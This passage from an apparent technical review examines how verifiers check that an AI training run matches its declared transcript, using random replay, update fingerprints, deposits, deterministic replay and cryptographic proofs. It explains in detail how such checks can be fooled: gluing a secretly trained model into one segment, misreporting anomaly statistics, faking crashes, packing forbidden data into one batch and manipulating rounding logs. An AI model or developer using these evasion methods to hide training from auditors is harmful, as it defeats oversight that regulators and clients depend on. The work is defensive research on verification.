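Suppose b of the N segments are false and the verifier replays m of them, chosen at random. Assume also that replaying a false segment always exposes it. One random segment is genuine with probability 1 − b/N, so m independent draws are all genuine with probability (1 − b/N)^m. The chance of catching the prover is therefore about

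Pr[caught] ≈ 1 − (1 − b/N)^m

A real verifier wouldn't replay the same segment twice, which makes its chances slightly better. The exact formula, which *ReplayAudit* uses, multiplies the chances of m draws without repetition:

Pr[caught] = 1 − (N − b)/N × (N − b − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − b − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

For a transcript with 2,000 segments, it gives these results:

| False segments | Chance of catching the prover with 100 replays | Replays needed for a 99% chance |
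|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,980 |
| 10 | 40% | 737 |
| 50 | 93% | 174 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 88 |

The simpler formula gives 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4% for the last row.

The number of segments a verifier must replay depends on what share of the transcript is false, and hardly at all on the length of the run. Replaying about 90 segments gives a 99% chance of catching a transcript that is 5% false, whether it has 2,000 segments or two million. The verifier can therefore save computation by asking for shorter segments. Dividing a run into 20,000 segments instead of 2,000 reduces the share covered by 90 replays from 4.5% to 0.45%, but makes the log ten times as large.

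When the number of false segments is fixed, the chance of catching at least one depends on the share of the run that the verifier replays. If only one segment is false, a verifier who replays 5% of the segments has a 5% chance of catching it, however long the run is.

Longer segments make a continuous stretch of false training harder to catch. A stretch that covers 5% of the run fills 100 segments if the run is divided into 2,000, but only 25 if it is divided into 500. If the verifier replays 5% of the run in both cases, its chance of catching the prover falls from 99.5% to about 73%. The same arithmetic applies to inspectors who examine a random sample of chips.

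### A false past in one segment

The formula counts false segments, regardless of how much each one hides. Every replay starts from a logged checkpoint, which the verifier takes as given. *ReplayAudit* points out that a corrupted state doesn't invalidate later steps, because the prover can compute them correctly from it.

In the one-weight world, suppose a developer has secretly trained a weight up to 20 on forbidden data. It then submits this transcript, which lists only permitted batches:

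| Step | Logged movement | Declared batch | Result of a replay | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 to 20 | 6 | 5 | No |
| 3 | 20 to 13 | 6 | 13 | Yes |
| 4 | 13 to 9.5 | 6 | 9.5 | Yes |

Without the secret training on the forbidden data, the same batches would have produced a final weight of 5.75 instead of 9.5, yet only one of the four steps is false.

With a real network, the developer would train a decoy on permitted data, jump to the weights of the secret model, and continue training from there on permitted data. Choi and colleagues call this a gluing attack. If the transcript has 2,000 segments and only the one with the jump is false, replaying 100 segments at random will miss it 95% of the time, however long the secret run lasted.

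The attack is more useful to a developer with something to hide than to a thief who wants to save work. Every genuine segment takes real training, so a thief who does little training has a transcript short enough for the verifier to replay in full. A developer willing to use compute on the decoy as well as the secret run can make the transcript as long as an honest one.

### Checking every segment without replaying it

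Random replay is weak at detecting a splice, so the verifier also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. Choi and colleagues identify suspicious segments by combining their memorization test with the size of each weight change and sudden changes in the loss on held-out data. They then replay those segments as a final test. They estimate that their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run.

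A forger can make the jump between two unrelated models less visible by spreading it over several segments, but then more segments are false. If the two models are a distance D apart and no ordinary segment moves the weights by more than u, the forger needs at least D / u false segments to keep each movement within the ordinary range. If u is 1% of D, that makes at least 100 false segments, and replaying 100 randomly chosen segments out of 2,000 would catch the forger with about 99.5% probability. Measuring every movement and replaying a random sample is therefore much more effective than doing either alone.

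This defense has two weaknesses. First, the forger can declare a high learning rate so that large movements look ordinary, so the verifier has to know what is normal for the type of model and the stage of training. Second, the distance D may be small. A developer could leave the declared run at some checkpoint, train briefly on forbidden data, and log the result as the next checkpoint. The weights might move no further than in an ordinary segment, and the loss might hardly change. If the developer ends with a little training on the declared data, the memorization test may not reveal the change either, and the verifier would again have only a 5% chance of catching it.

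It also matters who takes the measurements. In *ReplayAudit*, the provider reports the loss and the size of the update at every step, and the auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these values are. The auditor then draws 80% of its sample from the most unusual 15% of steps, and the rest from all the steps that remain. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the paper's formula gives a single false step these chances of selection:

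| How the auditor chooses | Chance of selecting the false step |
|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 5% |
| By rank, with the false step among the most unusual 15% | 27% |
| By rank, with the false step reported as ordinary | 1% |

A provider who reports ordinary values for the splice therefore makes it less likely to be checked than it would be under a purely random draw. Sealing the records stops the provider from changing the values later, but it doesn't make them true. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor caught a false report by replaying an update whose size was logged as zero and finding that it was about 0.085. This worked only because the auditor had selected that step. A verifier can avoid this problem by measuring the movements itself from the committed checkpoints, but it needs access to every checkpoint.

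Even with truthful reports, the ranking helps only against some kinds of cheating. In three 200-step runs, *ReplayAudit* put 9 of 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate in the most unusual group. In three other runs of the same length, it put only 1 of 15 skipped updates there. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, the ranking shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but lengthened them by 38% when updates were skipped. The researchers set the sample sizes for this comparison using the positions of the false steps, which a real auditor would not know.

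### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* method replaces a long series of stored checkpoints with a fingerprint of the weights at every update. Each fingerprint is a hash of the weights' projections onto fixed directions.

For a model with two weights, 3 and 4, such a fingerprint along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is the projection 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Changing only one weight changes the projection, but changing both can leave it the same, for instance with weights of 5 and 2.5. Liu and Sharma prove more generally that, with l random directions, a change that leaves the projections of a row of weights the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

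For each update, the recording program on the trainer's machine goes through these steps:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's memory before the update, together with hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It draws a random number from the record and a secret key. In the main tests, this selected 1% of updates.
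4. If the number selects the update, the program runs the declared computation again and compares the results. It also records the value of one randomly chosen weight from both computations.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder records without breaking the chain.

The batch hashes also cover short passages of text, so a verifier can search the records for a particular passage and check whether a model trained on, say, a set of test questions.

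The trainer can't limit its cheating to updates that will escape a replay, because the draw comes after the program has recorded the result. The trainer sends the records to the verifier during the run. The verifier checks the signatures, the chain and the recorded replays, but doesn't have to replay anything itself.

#### What the soundness theorem guarantees

The theorem limits the chance that a transcript with at least k invalid updates will pass. In words, each invalid update gives the program another chance to catch the trainer, and the chances of escape multiply:

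Pr[accepted] ≤ ε^k

Here ε is an upper limit on the chance that one invalid update goes undetected. It can't be lower than the share of updates the program leaves unchecked, which is 0.99 in the main tests. The theorem therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of catching a single invalid update, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100, and a 99% chance of catching at least one of about 460.

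The guarantee is weaker still for changes that don't affect the fingerprint or the optimizer's memory. A replay reveals such a change only if the one weight the program picks at random was altered. A change to a few dozen weights out of two billion would almost certainly go undetected. Such a small change might have little effect on the model, and in the experiments, attempts to hide useful changes from the fingerprint failed.

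#### Whether it catches a splice

The program checks that each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced, so the trainer can't swap the model between updates. The splice has to happen inside an update, where the trainer declares an ordinary training step but returns another model's weights. Replaying that update would expose the splice, because nearly every weight would be different. But the program replays only one update in a hundred, so it misses the splice 99% of the time. To catch it with 99% probability, the program would have to replay 99% of the run, which would nearly double the computation.

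Showing the verifier the random projections themselves, instead of their hashes, is a small design change that might help. Random projections roughly preserve relative distances, so the verifier could look for a jump at every update. Hashing removes this information, because the hashes of two similar sets of weights differ as much as those of two unrelated ones.

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when a trainer adds, removes or replaces enough data to poison a model. In those tests they spread the altered data evenly over the run, which made many updates invalid. A trainer could instead put all the forbidden documents into one batch. A batch of 16 million tokens, the size Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, has room for thousands of documents. The transcript would then contain only one invalid update, and the verifier would have a 1% chance of catching it. However, a single batch might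 not affect the model as much as the same documents spread over the run.

#### Overheads and the recording program

Liu and Sharma trained their larger models on two GPUs, either with a copy of a 1.03-billion-parameter model on each or with a 2.02-billion-parameter model split between them. The method added at most 19% to the running time and at most 11% to memory use. The extra time was low partly because the program copied data while the GPUs were exchanging results. Frontier runs use thousands of GPUs, and Liu and Sharma didn't test the method at that scale.

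*Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026) also relies on random sampling. Liu and Sharma describe its protocol as the closest to *Training Witnesses*, but with resource-intensive checkpointing and replay instead of quick fingerprints. In a comparison on a 100-million-parameter model, a simple version of that protocol slowed training far more than fingerprinting did for the same detection rate. Fingerprints save computation and storage, but at the same sampling rate a single splice is equally likely to escape either method.

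The small amount of recomputation also depends on trusting the recording program. The program draws the segments and replays them on a machine that the trainer controls, whereas in an ordinary audit the verifier does both on its own machines. The soundness theorem holds only if the trainer can't alter the program.

To prevent such changes, Liu and Sharma hide the program's keys in disguised code and have the program check itself for changes. They call part of this protection best-effort. They gave the software to an AI agent running on the Kimi K3 model and told it to produce a valid but false transcript. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. This is some evidence that the software resists casual tampering, but little evidence that it would resist a company or state with months and a team of specialists. Liu and Sharma don't claim that the disguise is secure against every attack,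 and they had no professional security audit. The program could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, but this would be slower.

The proof also assumes that a trainer gets one attempt, so an aborted run counts as a failure. That rule would be hard to enforce in large runs, which often crash for innocent reasons. If the verifier lets the trainer resume from an earlier point, the trainer could fake a crash whenever the program selects a false update, and then try again. The verifier would at least need to keep the records from before each crash and require a replay of the interrupted update.

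### Making cheating unprofitable

A 5% chance of detection may be enough if the prover cares only about money. Suppose a client pays $1,000 for a run that costs the prover $800, and pays nothing if the prover fails the check. The prover saves $40 by skipping 100 of the 2,000 segments. If the verifier replays one random segment, it catches the prover 5% of the time, so the prover loses an average of $50 in fees, which is $10 more than it saved.

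A worker who skips b of the N segments saves b/N of the cost but, if the verifier replays one segment, loses b/N of the fee on average. Skipping therefore lowers the worker's expected profit whenever the fee exceeds the cost. Skipping a single segment saves only 40 cents.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* builds a protocol on this idea, for a blockchain that pays untrusted workers to train models. It defines incentive security as the property that no prover can gain by cheating to save computation, even though some cheating may go undetected. The protocol assigns the random seeds and checks a random selection of stages. The number of stages it has to check grows only with the logarithm of the number of epochs, or stays constant if workers put down a deposit about as large as the reward.

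Verifiers need an incentive too. If nearly every worker is honest, a verifier can approve everything without looking and will seldom be wrong. The protocol therefore includes a "capture-the-flag" game, which rewards verifiers for finding planted flags, so they have a reason to check carefully even when no worker cheats.

Su and colleagues use deposits in OVIG, their protocol for outsourced training. The worker commits to the endpoints of all segments, and a committee replays a random selection. If any selected segment fails, the worker loses the fee and forfeits some or all of the deposit. Leaving aside the small risk that an honest worker fails, honesty pays better when

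p × (R + L) > S + (1 − p) × V

where p is the chance of catching the cheater, R the fee, L the forfeited deposit, S the cost that cheating saves, and V any private benefit the cheater gets if it succeeds. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

For a job of a million steps in 500 segments, Su and colleagues calculate how the share of segments that the committee replays affects the deposit and the extra computation:

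| Share of segments replayed | Required deposit | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,436 | 3.1% |
| 5% | $493 | 14.3% |
| 10% | $256 | 28.4% |
| 15% | $181 | 42.4% |

OVIG caught every attack in the segments that the committee replayed. In one set of tests, Su and colleagues altered 200 of 1,000 segments and then checked all 1,000. If a worker altered a single segment and the committee replayed 5% of the segments, the alteration would go undetected 95% of the time, and only the deposit would deter the worker.

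The required deposit grows quickly with V. Suppose someone offers the worker on the $1,000 job a $5,000 bribe to hide a backdoor in one segment, and the verifier has a 5% chance of finding it. The worker's expected gain is 0.95 × $5,000 = $4,750, so the deposit would have to be about $94,000 to make honesty more profitable. With a 50% chance of detection, a $4,000 deposit would be enough, but the verifier would have to replay half the run.

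Random checks are more likely to catch a worker who skips more training, because each skipped segment saves computation but also raises the chance of being caught. According to the incentive-scheme paper, random checks catch more severe attacks in general with higher probability, but this isn't true of a splice, where one false segment can hide any amount of secret training.

Incentives therefore suit paid workers, whose possible gains are small and whose deposits the client can keep. They are much less reliable against a state that wants to hide a military AI program, because V could be enormous and no other state holds a deposit large enough to match it. The penalty would depend on how other governments reacted, and the state might expect to withstand that. Repeated cheating is risky, since 14 runs with a 5% chance of detection each lead to at least one discovery about half the time, but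 a state might need only one run.

A verifier who must rule out even a single splice may have to re-run the entire training run. If the results differ, the verifier and the trainer can use binary search to find where they first diverge, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes. With 2,000 segments, that takes about 11 comparisons.

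## Can training be replayed exactly?

A verifier can replay training exactly, and if it uses the same type of GPU as the prover, the extra computing time can be very small. Getting identical results on different types of GPU takes far more. Open-1B, the first language model designed to allow this, trained at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software. Exact replay removes the tolerance that most known forgeries exploit. The binary search for the point where two runs diverge also depends on exact replay, because it compares hashes, which match only if the results are identical.

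### Why the same step gives different results

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show this with three numbers in float16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

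Near the top of its range, float16 can represent only every 32nd whole number, so −65,503 in the second line rounds to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

Each gradient in a training step is a sum of many products, and a GPU splits such a sum among thousands of threads. GPUs differ in the number and size of their processing units, so the standard software libraries divide the same sum differently on each type of GPU. The order of addition can even change between two runs on one GPU. In a common fast method, each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on small delays. Studies of trained models in use have found further influences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists the library version and the batch size, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025)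 adds the number of GPUs that share the model.

Some differences come from the chips. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units to find out how the units add. For a block of 16 products in float16, the A100 generation adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight. The newer H100 generation adds the running total and all 16 products at once and keeps one more bit. The same instruction can therefore give different results on the two chips.

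*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation deterministic if it always gives the same bits on the same machine, and reproducible if it also gives those bits on different hardware. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but using it doesn't make the results reproducible.

### Rounding away the differences

The differences caused by adding numbers in a different order usually start in the last digits, so one remedy is to calculate with extra digits and then round them off. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh train in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. This removes almost all the differences, but the few that remain are enough to make two runs diverge.

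Suppose both parties round to two decimals. The trainer's GPU gives 1.23499 and the auditor's gives 1.23501, so the trainer rounds to 1.23 and the auditor to 1.24. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

But the auditor must not copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 1.23001 and the auditor gets 1.22999, both round to 1.23, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 1.22. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its result is further than a set threshold from the rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore".

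Srivastava and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 language model for one epoch. They used three types of Nvidia GPU (A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti), and every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights.

| | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | GPT-2 on Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Rounding log per step, compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
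| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time per step | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time per step | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The slowdown for the trainer is 17% to 38%, but this probably understates the overhead. A GPT-2 step on 512 tokens takes about 6 × 117 million × 512 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹¹ operations, which any of these GPUs could do in well under a second in 32-bit arithmetic. The eight-second baseline therefore probably already includes slow 64-bit arithmetic and the inefficiencies of a prototype.

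The log is also large, because it covers the output of every layer. For ResNet-50, it takes about as much space per step as the weights, and roughly 7.5 terabytes for the whole run. The auditor needs very little of it. In an average ResNet-50 step, the auditor had to correct only about 25 of some 456 million rounding decisions, but nobody can yet predict which ones will need correcting.

A dishonest trainer could use the log to influence the result. If the auditor's value is close to a rounding boundary in n places, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ final models. Srivastava and colleagues think these models are unlikely to contain a chosen backdoor, because hardware differences moved the final weights by only 1.1 units, compared with 133 for a change in data order. However, this argument assumes that the auditor follows the log only near a boundary. The published correction rule doesn't check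 for that, so a trainer could reverse the rounding of other values too unless the auditor adds the check.

### Settling a dispute by redoing one operation

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe how a client without much computing power can settle a dispute between two trainers. Verde and Open-1B both come from Gensyn, a company that is building a network for outsourced training and therefore has a commercial interest in the method. The client gives both trainers the same task, and a referee, who may be the client, compares their work:

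1. Each trainer sends a hash of its final result. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, the trainers send hashes of their intermediate checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree. The trainers re-run the stretch before it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they have isolated a single step.
3. For that step, each trainer sends a hash for every operation, in order. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
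4. If the trainers agree on the inputs of that operation but not on its output, the referee recomputes it. If they disagree about the inputs or about which operation comes next, the referee can settle the matter from earlier hashes or the client's instructions.

Suppose the trainers in the one-weight run agree that the weight reached 4 after the first step, but one reports a final weight of 5 and the other 5.5. The second step subtracts 4 from 6, halves the result, and adds that to 4. Both trainers report 2 for the subtraction, but one reports 1 for the halving and the other 1.5, so the referee only has to halve 2 to settle the dispute.

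For a run of a million steps, binary search takes 20 rounds to find the disputed step, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Verde has the trainers send up to about 100 hashes at a time. Each round narrows the search to a hundredth of the previous stretch, so three rounds are enough to find the step (100³ = 1,000,000), and a fourth finds the disputed operation within it.

Sending more hashes per round also reduces the training that each trainer has to repeat. If it keeps N checkpoints at each level, it repeats a fraction

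1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

of the run. This is about 1% for N = 100, but for N = 2 it adds up to the whole run. On the other hand, 100 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion parameters take up several terabytes.

The guarantee depends on at least one trainer being honest. If both return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they return different false results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. For paid work, a client can reduce this risk by hiring competitors who are unlikely to collude. A regulator checking a secretive developer would have to find an independent party with enough hardware to repeat the run, and the developer would have to give that party its data. But the referee needs little computing power, so a court or an international body could settle a dispute about a model too large for it to train.

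#### The cost of a fixed order

Verde requires honest trainers to get identical results on different GPUs. Its library of reproducible operations, RepOps, achieves this by fixing the order in which the terms of every sum are added. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. The GPU can work on many entries at once, but it must add the terms within each entry in the fixed order.

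On an A100 GPU, RepOps made training a Llama model with about a billion parameters take 67% longer. On the older T4, it took 374% longer. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, took 312% longer on the A100, partly because small matrices leave much of the GPU idle when the order of operations is fixed. This version of RepOps worked only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one GPU at a time. These slowdowns are relative to ordinary 32-bit training. Developers normally train large models in 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster, so the slowdown compared with normal practice would have been larger.

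### Deterministic training on one type of GPU

If the verifier has the same type of GPU as the prover, exact replay only requires deterministic training. Developers already want determinism because it lets them repeat a failed run exactly to find out what went wrong. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *DASH* that deterministic training is increasingly standard practice in industry.

The main difficulty is the backward pass of attention, where many of the GPU's processors compute parts of the same gradient that must then be added together. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention, has a deterministic mode that adds these parts in a fixed order. Processors must wait for one another, which reduces the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that the processors start on different parts of the text and seldom have to wait. This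 made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as in the existing deterministic mode. Since attention is only part of the work, the gain for a whole layer averaged about 5%.

Another solution is to use a sum that doesn't depend on order. Whole numbers can be added in any order with the same result as long as they stay within range, so a program can convert the contributions to multiples of a tiny fixed unit before adding them. Open-1B uses such a format for part of the attention gradient. *FoldAttention* (2026), which also uses an order-free sum, reports that the time for a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic attention. Three runs of 2,000 steps produced identical weights. This is the best published evidence that determinism can add almost no training time, although the model was small and the runs were short.

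*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides evidence from a much larger system. DeepSeek built deterministic programs for the whole of training and describes the overhead as minimal, but gives no figure. Its model sends each token to a few specialist subnetworks, or experts, which may be on different GPUs. Messages from several GPUs can arrive in any order, so DeepSeek gave each sender its own area of memory and fixed the order in which results are combined. It also replaced Nvidia's matrix library, which can change the order of additions when the batch size changes.

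In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers and learns from a score for each one, so a full replay must reproduce the answers as well as the weight updates. A rounding difference that changes one word can change everything the model writes after it. Deterministic text generation initially reduced throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Later work reduced this drop to about 34% and extended the method to reproducible reinforcement learning.

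A verifier without the prover's type of GPU might be able to imitate it in software. Hawkeye reproduces the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and matched the chips exactly in 100,000 random tests. The prover can train at full speed and only has to say which GPU it used. But the imitation is slow, and Badash and colleagues have not yet extended it to attention or whole models.

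### Replaying a cluster's work on one machine

Large runs use many GPUs, each of which computes a gradient for its share of the batch. The usual communication software then adds these gradients in an order that depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. A verifier with one GPU can't reproduce that order unless the prover has fixed it in advance.

Donaghy and colleagues solved this problem for Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that they trained on 400 billion tokens. They used 48 H100 GPUs in six machines for about 28 days. Within each machine, the GPUs' gradients are always added in the same sequence. The machines then combine their totals in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on. With four machines, the order is

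(g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)

A single computer can process the same shares one after another and add them in this order. The order of the training data depends only on a random seed, not on the number of GPUs. With these rules, Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors should all be able to reproduce any step exactly.

The table shows how many tokens per second each version processed.

| Version | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
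|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a hash of every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

On six machines, the 8-bit version was 5.2 times slower than ordinary training, and 6.7 times slower with the hashes that an audit needs. Most of the slowdown comes from the calculations within each GPU. Adding gradients across machines in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as the usual method with two machines and 3.54 times as long with six, partly because six machines form three pairs, which can't themselves be paired evenly. At a fivefold slowdown, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken over 150 million GPU-hours instead of 31 million.

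Donaghy and colleagues trained in 8-bit arithmetic to save time, but the model's loss ended about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit comparison model. Making up that difference would take roughly five times as much data, according to the curve they fitted to Open-1B's progress. They expect to remove most of the hashing overhead by computing the hashes on the GPUs, but the fivefold slowdown from the extra data would remain.

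These results suggest that a regulator should try to obtain the same type of GPU that the developer used, rather than ask the developer to make training reproducible on all hardware. The developer would still have to fix the order in which its cluster adds gradients, so that the regulator could replay a segment on fewer GPUs.

### What exact replay rules out

If the verifier allows no tolerance, invented checkpoints fail in every segment it replays. The forgery with a tiny learning rate passed only because its errors stayed below the tolerance. If a forger invents all 2,000 segments this way, an exact replay of any one of them exposes the forgery. Exact replay also exposes secret training data, even if the developer spreads it across segments so that it moves the weights only slightly in each one.

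With exact replay, honest provers also no longer risk failing because of hardware noise, and the verifier doesn't have to calibrate a tolerance for each model. The prover can commit to every step with a 32-byte hash, which comes to about 38 MB for the 1.2 million steps of the Llama run. The prover still has to keep some checkpoints, but it can regenerate the rest when the verifier asks for them.

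The verifier can check the random starting weights exactly if the prover has to generate them from a declared seed with a standard program. The verifier runs the same program and compares the hashes. This would prevent a forger from rearranging random values to resemble a stolen model, a trick that the statistical test for random weights failed to detect.

A well-calibrated tolerance may still be better than exact replay for some clients, such as those who only want to deter lazy workers. Su and colleagues estimate that deterministic replay adds about 68% to the computation needed for training, compared with 14.3% for their own gradient-based check. It also needs over 1,000 times as much storage.

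Exact replay can't expose a false segment that the verifier never replays, and a single such segment can hide a secretly trained model. Donaghy and colleagues propose to cover every step of Open-1B by dividing the work among many volunteers. Exact replay makes this possible because the hash at the end of one volunteer's step must match the hash at the start of the next. A main-phase step would take one H100 roughly 15 to 20 minutes, and the whole audit would take about as much computation as the training. The volunteers would have to be honest, or several would have to check each step.

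If someone found a valid sequence of training steps that led to stolen weights and took little compute to produce, it would pass even a complete exact replay. Exact replay can also miss training done before the declared run. Requiring the run to start from a declared seed prevents a developer from passing off trained weights as random ones, but the developer could first train a secret model and use it to write the training data for the declared run. Every step would replay exactly, and the transcript would leave out the computation that produced the data.

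## Can cryptographic proofs replace re-running?

In principle, a developer can prove to a verifier that it carried out every step of a training run correctly, without the verifier re-running anything or seeing the data or the weights. Researchers have built such proofs for small networks and for single steps of fine-tuning. Proving a large language model's entire training run would still take far too much computation. The most detailed design for runs of that size proves only a random sample of the steps, and nobody has built it yet.

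### How a proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, define a zero-knowledge proof of training as one which shows that the prover correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. In outline, it works like this:

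1. The prover commits to the training data, the starting weights and the final weights. Both sides know the training algorithm.
2. The prover writes every operation of the run as an equation. In the one-weight run, "move halfway to the batch" becomes 2W₁ = W₀ + x₁ for the first step and 2W₂ = W₁ + x₂ for the second.
3. The prover shows that the committed numbers, together with intermediate results that it keeps hidden, satisfy all the equations.
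4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitments.

For the run from 0 to 4 to 5, the equations are 2 × 4 = 0 + 8 and 2 × 5 = 4 + 6. The verifier learns that the hidden numbers satisfy the equations, but not what the numbers are.

Checking takes much less work than training because the verifier can use random tests. Suppose a prover claims that AB = C for matrices A, B and C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If the first row of C should be (19, 22) and the prover claims (19, 23), then with r = (3, 5) the first entry of A(Br) is 167 and the first entry of Cr is 172. For matrices with n rows and columns, this test takes about 3n² multiplications, whereas computing the product in the usual way takes n³. At Llama 3.1 405B's width of 16,384, the test takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications. Proof systems apply similar tests to committed numbers,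 so the verifier doesn't have to see the matrices.

A cryptographic proof of the whole training run would solve three problems with replay. First, it would keep the data and weights secret. A verifier who replays segments sees both, which a company may not want to show a regulator and a state would hardly show a rival. Second, the verifier would no longer need a tolerance, because an equation either holds or doesn't. Third, the proof would cover every step, including those that replay leaves unchecked, so a single splice would make it fail. To pass off a false statement, a forger would have to break the cryptography, which nobody knows how to do with a feasible amount of computation. The proof would therefore meet the strict standard of soundness that Choi and colleagues set for transcripts.

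A cryptographic proof shows only that the developer ran the declared algorithm on the committed data. It doesn't show that the data is what the developer says it is, or that the developer trained nothing else. If the statement being proved doesn't specify how the developer drew the starting weights, those weights could even come from a secret model.

### From logistic regression to language models

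In 2023, Garg and colleagues published an early practical protocol for proving that a committed model came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the protocol handles only logistic regression.

Neural networks are harder because they contain operations that don't translate easily into equations. One is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduces a proof specifically for ReLU and its gradient, and combines the proofs for different layers and steps instead of producing them in sequence. For an eight-layer network with 10 million weights, proving one update took less than a second.

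Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen, a system in which the proof for each new step also covers the proof for all earlier steps. However long the run, the final proof is 1.36 MB and the verifier checks it in about a tenth of a second. But producing the proof is slow. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on batches of 16 images, each step took 22 minutes to prove in an early version and about 15 minutes according to Liang and colleagues. At 15 minutes a step, proving the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run that Jia and colleagues used would take more than two years. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that any protocol that proves the entire training process needs work in proportion to the number of steps.

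Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the fine-tuning of language models in *zkLoRA*, which proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The researchers tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on one A100 GPU. For a single step on a single example, generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds. For the slowest model, proving a run through 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take about three months.

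Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques, so they instead prove how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One training step | 8 layers, 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
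| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | The whole run up to the current step | VGG-11, 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example | 3 to 13 billion weights | About 5 to 13 minutes, with commitments |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's loss on chosen texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |

A proof of the loss does not show how the developer reached the weights. It could still help with the memorization test of Choi and colleagues, because a developer could prove each checkpoint's losses without handing over the weights, although the verifier would have to see the texts.

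### Whole numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. This arithmetic has no rounding, and the order in which numbers are added doesn't change the result. The random tests depend on both properties. To use these tests, the prover converts each weight to a whole number by multiplying it by a fixed scale and dropping any digits after the decimal point. With a scale of 100, a weight of 4.373 becomes 437.

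GPUs train with floating-point numbers and round results as they go. Just above 256, the bfloat16 format can represent only every second whole number, so a GPU that rounds to this format after each addition computes 256 + 1 as 256. The whole-number version gives 257, so a proof of that version covers a different calculation from the one the GPU ran.

Switching to whole-number arithmetic matters little when someone uses a finished model, because the outputs are nearly the same. In training, small differences grow from step to step, and the whole-number version would end at different weights from the released ones. The developer would have to either train in whole numbers from the start, which no frontier developer is known to do, or prove the rounding as well.

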